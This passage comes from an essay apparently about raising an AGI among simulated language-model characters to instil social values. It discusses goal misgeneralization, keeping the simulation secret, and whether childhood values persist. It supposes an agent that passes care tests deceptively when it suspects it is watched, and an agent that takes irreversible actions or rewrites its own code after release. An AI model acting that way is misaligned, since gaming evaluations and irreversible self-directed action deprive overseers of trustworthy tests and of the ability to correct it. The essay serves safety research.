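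Cannell answered that people might take part early on, but that the simulation wouldn't need them once it was running. His agents should learn to serve others' values across a wide variety of agents, situations and values, so that humans become one more case. People empathise with animals and even imaginary non-humans, which he explained as a side effect of a very general, "arguably overly general", mechanism.

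The coin experiments partly support Cannell, because variety produced a more robust goal. Brown and Young also found that agents whose training goals had more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object. However, variety helps only with the features that vary. If all of Ada's neighbours run on one base model, giving them different jobs and temperaments is like rearranging the obstacles while leaving the coin at the right-hand end. Cannell imagined societies of learning agents with different values, and those agents might vary more than Ada's neighbours do.

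The comparison with animals is weaker. People who care about animals have usually grown up among other people, and their concern is uneven, since many love dogs but eat pigs. Ada would have to extend her concern from imitations of people to real people.

The commenter also doubted that recognising agency is simple. An animatronic robot can give a strong impression of agency, but an AGI would be mistaken to try to empower it. Ada could make a similar mistake on a large scale. At the illustrative prices used earlier, 20 years of daily life for 25 characters cost $20,000 with a small model, or $40 per character per year. Satisfying a real person costs far more. If Ada valued characters and people equally, she might best satisfy her own values by neglecting the people and running as many grateful characters as she could afford.

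Part of the disagreement depends on what happens after the simulation. Cannell wants to perfect the design in simulation and then deploy agents in the real world, where they would learn human values. If that means raising a new agent among people, it would get its idea of a person from them, and the characters would only have helped to test the design. But the designers would again need the slow human company they had hoped to avoid, and the worry about the seed would remain. If they instead release Ada herself, she would keep the idea of a person she formed from the characters.

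They could also include a few real people throughout her upbringing. Two per cent of 3,000 hours of conversation is 60 hours, but the necessary share may be far higher, since people are much more complicated than coins. Those hours would also have to include times when treating a person like a character goes badly, because pleasant small talk would reward both goals equally.

### Keeping the simulation secret

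In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell wants to keep the agents ignorant of simulations mainly because suspicion would spoil the test. Suppose Ada's designers think there is a 50% chance that she cares about others. An agent that cares passes their test 95% of the time. An agent that doesn't care passes 30% of the time if it suspects nothing, and 90% of the time if it thinks someone is watching. A pass then raises the probability that Ada cares to 76% if she suspects nothing, but only to 51% if she thinks someone is watching.

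Cannell would raise the agents in low-tech worlds and let little information leave the simulation, in some cases only a score. He argues that intelligence wouldn't help the agents much, because a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might become a Plato at best, and more likely a farmer. Plato is an awkward example, though, because he described prisoners who mistake shadows on a cave wall for reality, much as the agents might mistake the simulation for reality.

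Language-model characters could easily reveal what they are, as the vampire Lestat did when he called himself an AI assistant. If this happened once in every 100,000 model calls, Ada would hear 18 such remarks over the 1.8 million calls behind her conversations. A filter that caught 95% of them would leave about one, but it might miss subtler clues, such as a medieval baker who understands germs. Questions about a model's own awareness also tend to make it drift out of character, and a curious learner would probably ask them.

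Designers could train a base model only on old texts, but it would have much less to learn from, and its characters would resemble modern people less. Leaving the town would also be harder for Ada, because she would have to learn about telephones and chatbots as well as about people. If Ada herself contains an ordinary language model, the secret can't be kept from her even at the start, because that model has already been trained on text about simulations.

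### Five correspondences

In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues criticise the use of simulated humans for research on real ones. They list five respects in which researchers would have to show that simulated humans are similar enough to real ones, and argue that nobody can yet show this for any of the five. The five do not all matter equally for raising an agent, which is a different purpose. The last column below is an assessment for Ada's case and is not part of their argument.

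| Correspondence | What it includes | Does Ada need it from her neighbours? |
|---|---|---|
| Control structures | The mechanisms that determine what someone does next | Only where a different mechanism leads to different reactions |
| Environments and embodied experience | Bodies, senses and physical surroundings | Yes, if her drives respond to faces, voices or touch |
| Evolutionary and personal histories | Innate drives, habits, beliefs and memories | They need to act as if they had a past |
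| Social and cultural contexts | Group effects and differences between cultures | Yes, because she learns their norms |
| Institutional contexts | Courts, schools, laboratories and their rules | Partly, though she could learn some of this later |

Kugele and colleagues use a digital copy of a pocket watch to illustrate the first correspondence. The copy reproduces the movement of the hands, but a researcher couldn't use it to find out what happens when someone tightens the hairspring. That makes it nearly useless as a model of the watch, yet a child could learn to tell the time from it. Similarly, Ada could learn from Isabella's anger even if the process behind it were nothing like a person's. But the child would be surprised when a real watch stopped because nobody had wound it, and Ada would be unprepared for any human reaction that the characters didn't copy.

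For the third correspondence, Ada's own history matters more than her neighbours', because a character can bear a grudge without having had parents. Ada needs something to replace the innate drives that evolution gave human children, and Kugele and colleagues emphasise that nobody knows exactly what those drives are.

Social effects are easy to overlook. Kugele and colleagues cite experiments by Latané and Darley in which people in larger groups felt less responsible for helping. An agent that had only seen individuals respond to a cry for help might wrongly assume that someone in a crowd would be sure to help.

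In discussing institutions, they describe a study of Bennington, a relatively isolated college in Vermont. Most students came from wealthy, conservative families but soon became liberal, and they remained so for decades. Ada's town would be far more isolated than the college, so any norms its characters shared could strongly influence her. But the students chose to go to Bennington, and may later have chosen friends who agreed with them.

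Kugele and colleagues suggest judging simulated agents by how well they adapt to a realistic environment rather than by how closely they resemble people. The equivalent for a town would be to judge the characters by how agents raised among them turn out.

### If the characters feel nothing

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a language model feels anything. Ada's drives could work even if her neighbours felt nothing, because drives respond to cues, as when goslings follow boots or people cry at films. The difficulty begins if she finds out that nobody in the town had feelings.

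In the earlier shorthand, her social reward is s × a × f, where f is the feeling she attributes to the other person. If a fixed detector sets f from smiles or kind words, her reward stays the same after the discovery, and she keeps caring about anything that shows those cues, including the animatronic robot. If f depends on what she believes, f falls to zero for the characters. That would be the right response, as long as she didn't extend it to humans. But she would have learned that all her closest friends felt nothing, which would give her some reason to doubt the next person she met, especially in a text conversation.

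She would also have a motive to doubt that a sufferer is fully a person, since the doubt would relieve the discomfort of sympathy. In Ada's case, that doubt would once have been correct. Her pride in keeping promises might also weaken, since it would depend on imagining that her friends admired her, when those friends had never admired anyone.

Children learn that dolls and film characters aren't real without losing their concern for people, presumably because they know real people too. This suggests telling Ada early that the characters aren't real, while she has humans to compare them with, although that would break Cannell's rule of secrecy. No experiment has tested either approach. If the characters feel something, Ada's education also raises an ethical problem for its designers, because it requires hurting and deceiving some of the characters.

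### Would her childhood last?

Byrnes expects an agent with human-like social drives to fall outside the human range in other ways besides its drives and experience. For example, it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain has real ones. He doesn't know whether greater intelligence would systematically change the agent's motives, and sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. He hopes that testing the agent in simulation and inspecting its internal workings will provide further evidence of safety, but doubts that this would be enough.

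He also expects the agent to go on learning after it leaves, a point he emphasised in a January 2026 revision. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour at home, but after years in a distant city, the child may find that other habits and beliefs suit them better. As a first approximation, he would mostly ignore the childhood environment and expect the agent to settle into whatever suited its innate drives and the real world. On this view, the town's flaws would matter less, but the effects of a good upbringing would also fade.

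Byrnes considers that approximation too simple, partly because people from different cultures differ in lasting ways. An AGI may also take irreversible actions soon after its release, before experience has corrected it. It could change its own code more easily than people can change their brains, which could make its childhood desires permanent. Its childhood could also be much stranger than any human childhood.

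Brown and Young offer some evidence on how long early goals last. They trained agents to reach one kind of object for 3 million steps, then another kind for 3 million more. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't have them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have.

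A simple rule from the kind of psychological theory that inspired Brown and Young's own method shows how this can happen:

change in a cue's value = learning rate × (reward − total value of all cues present)

Suppose Ada's childhood has given kind words a value of 0.8. She then meets people who offer both kind words and human faces, and each meeting brings a reward of 1. Only 0.2 of the reward is unexpected, and the two cues share it equally, so kind words end up at 0.9 and human faces at 0.1. If she had encountered both cues together from the beginning, each would have reached 0.5. The order of her experiences could therefore matter as much as the amount, which is a reason to introduce real people early.

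The agents were small networks in mazes, so the results may not carry over to an agent like Ada. Also, nothing in the second stage penalised the old goal. If Ada learned to flatter people in the town, cold reactions outside might teach her to stop. But if she learned to put characters before people, she might live among people for years without ever having to choose between the two, so nothing would correct her.
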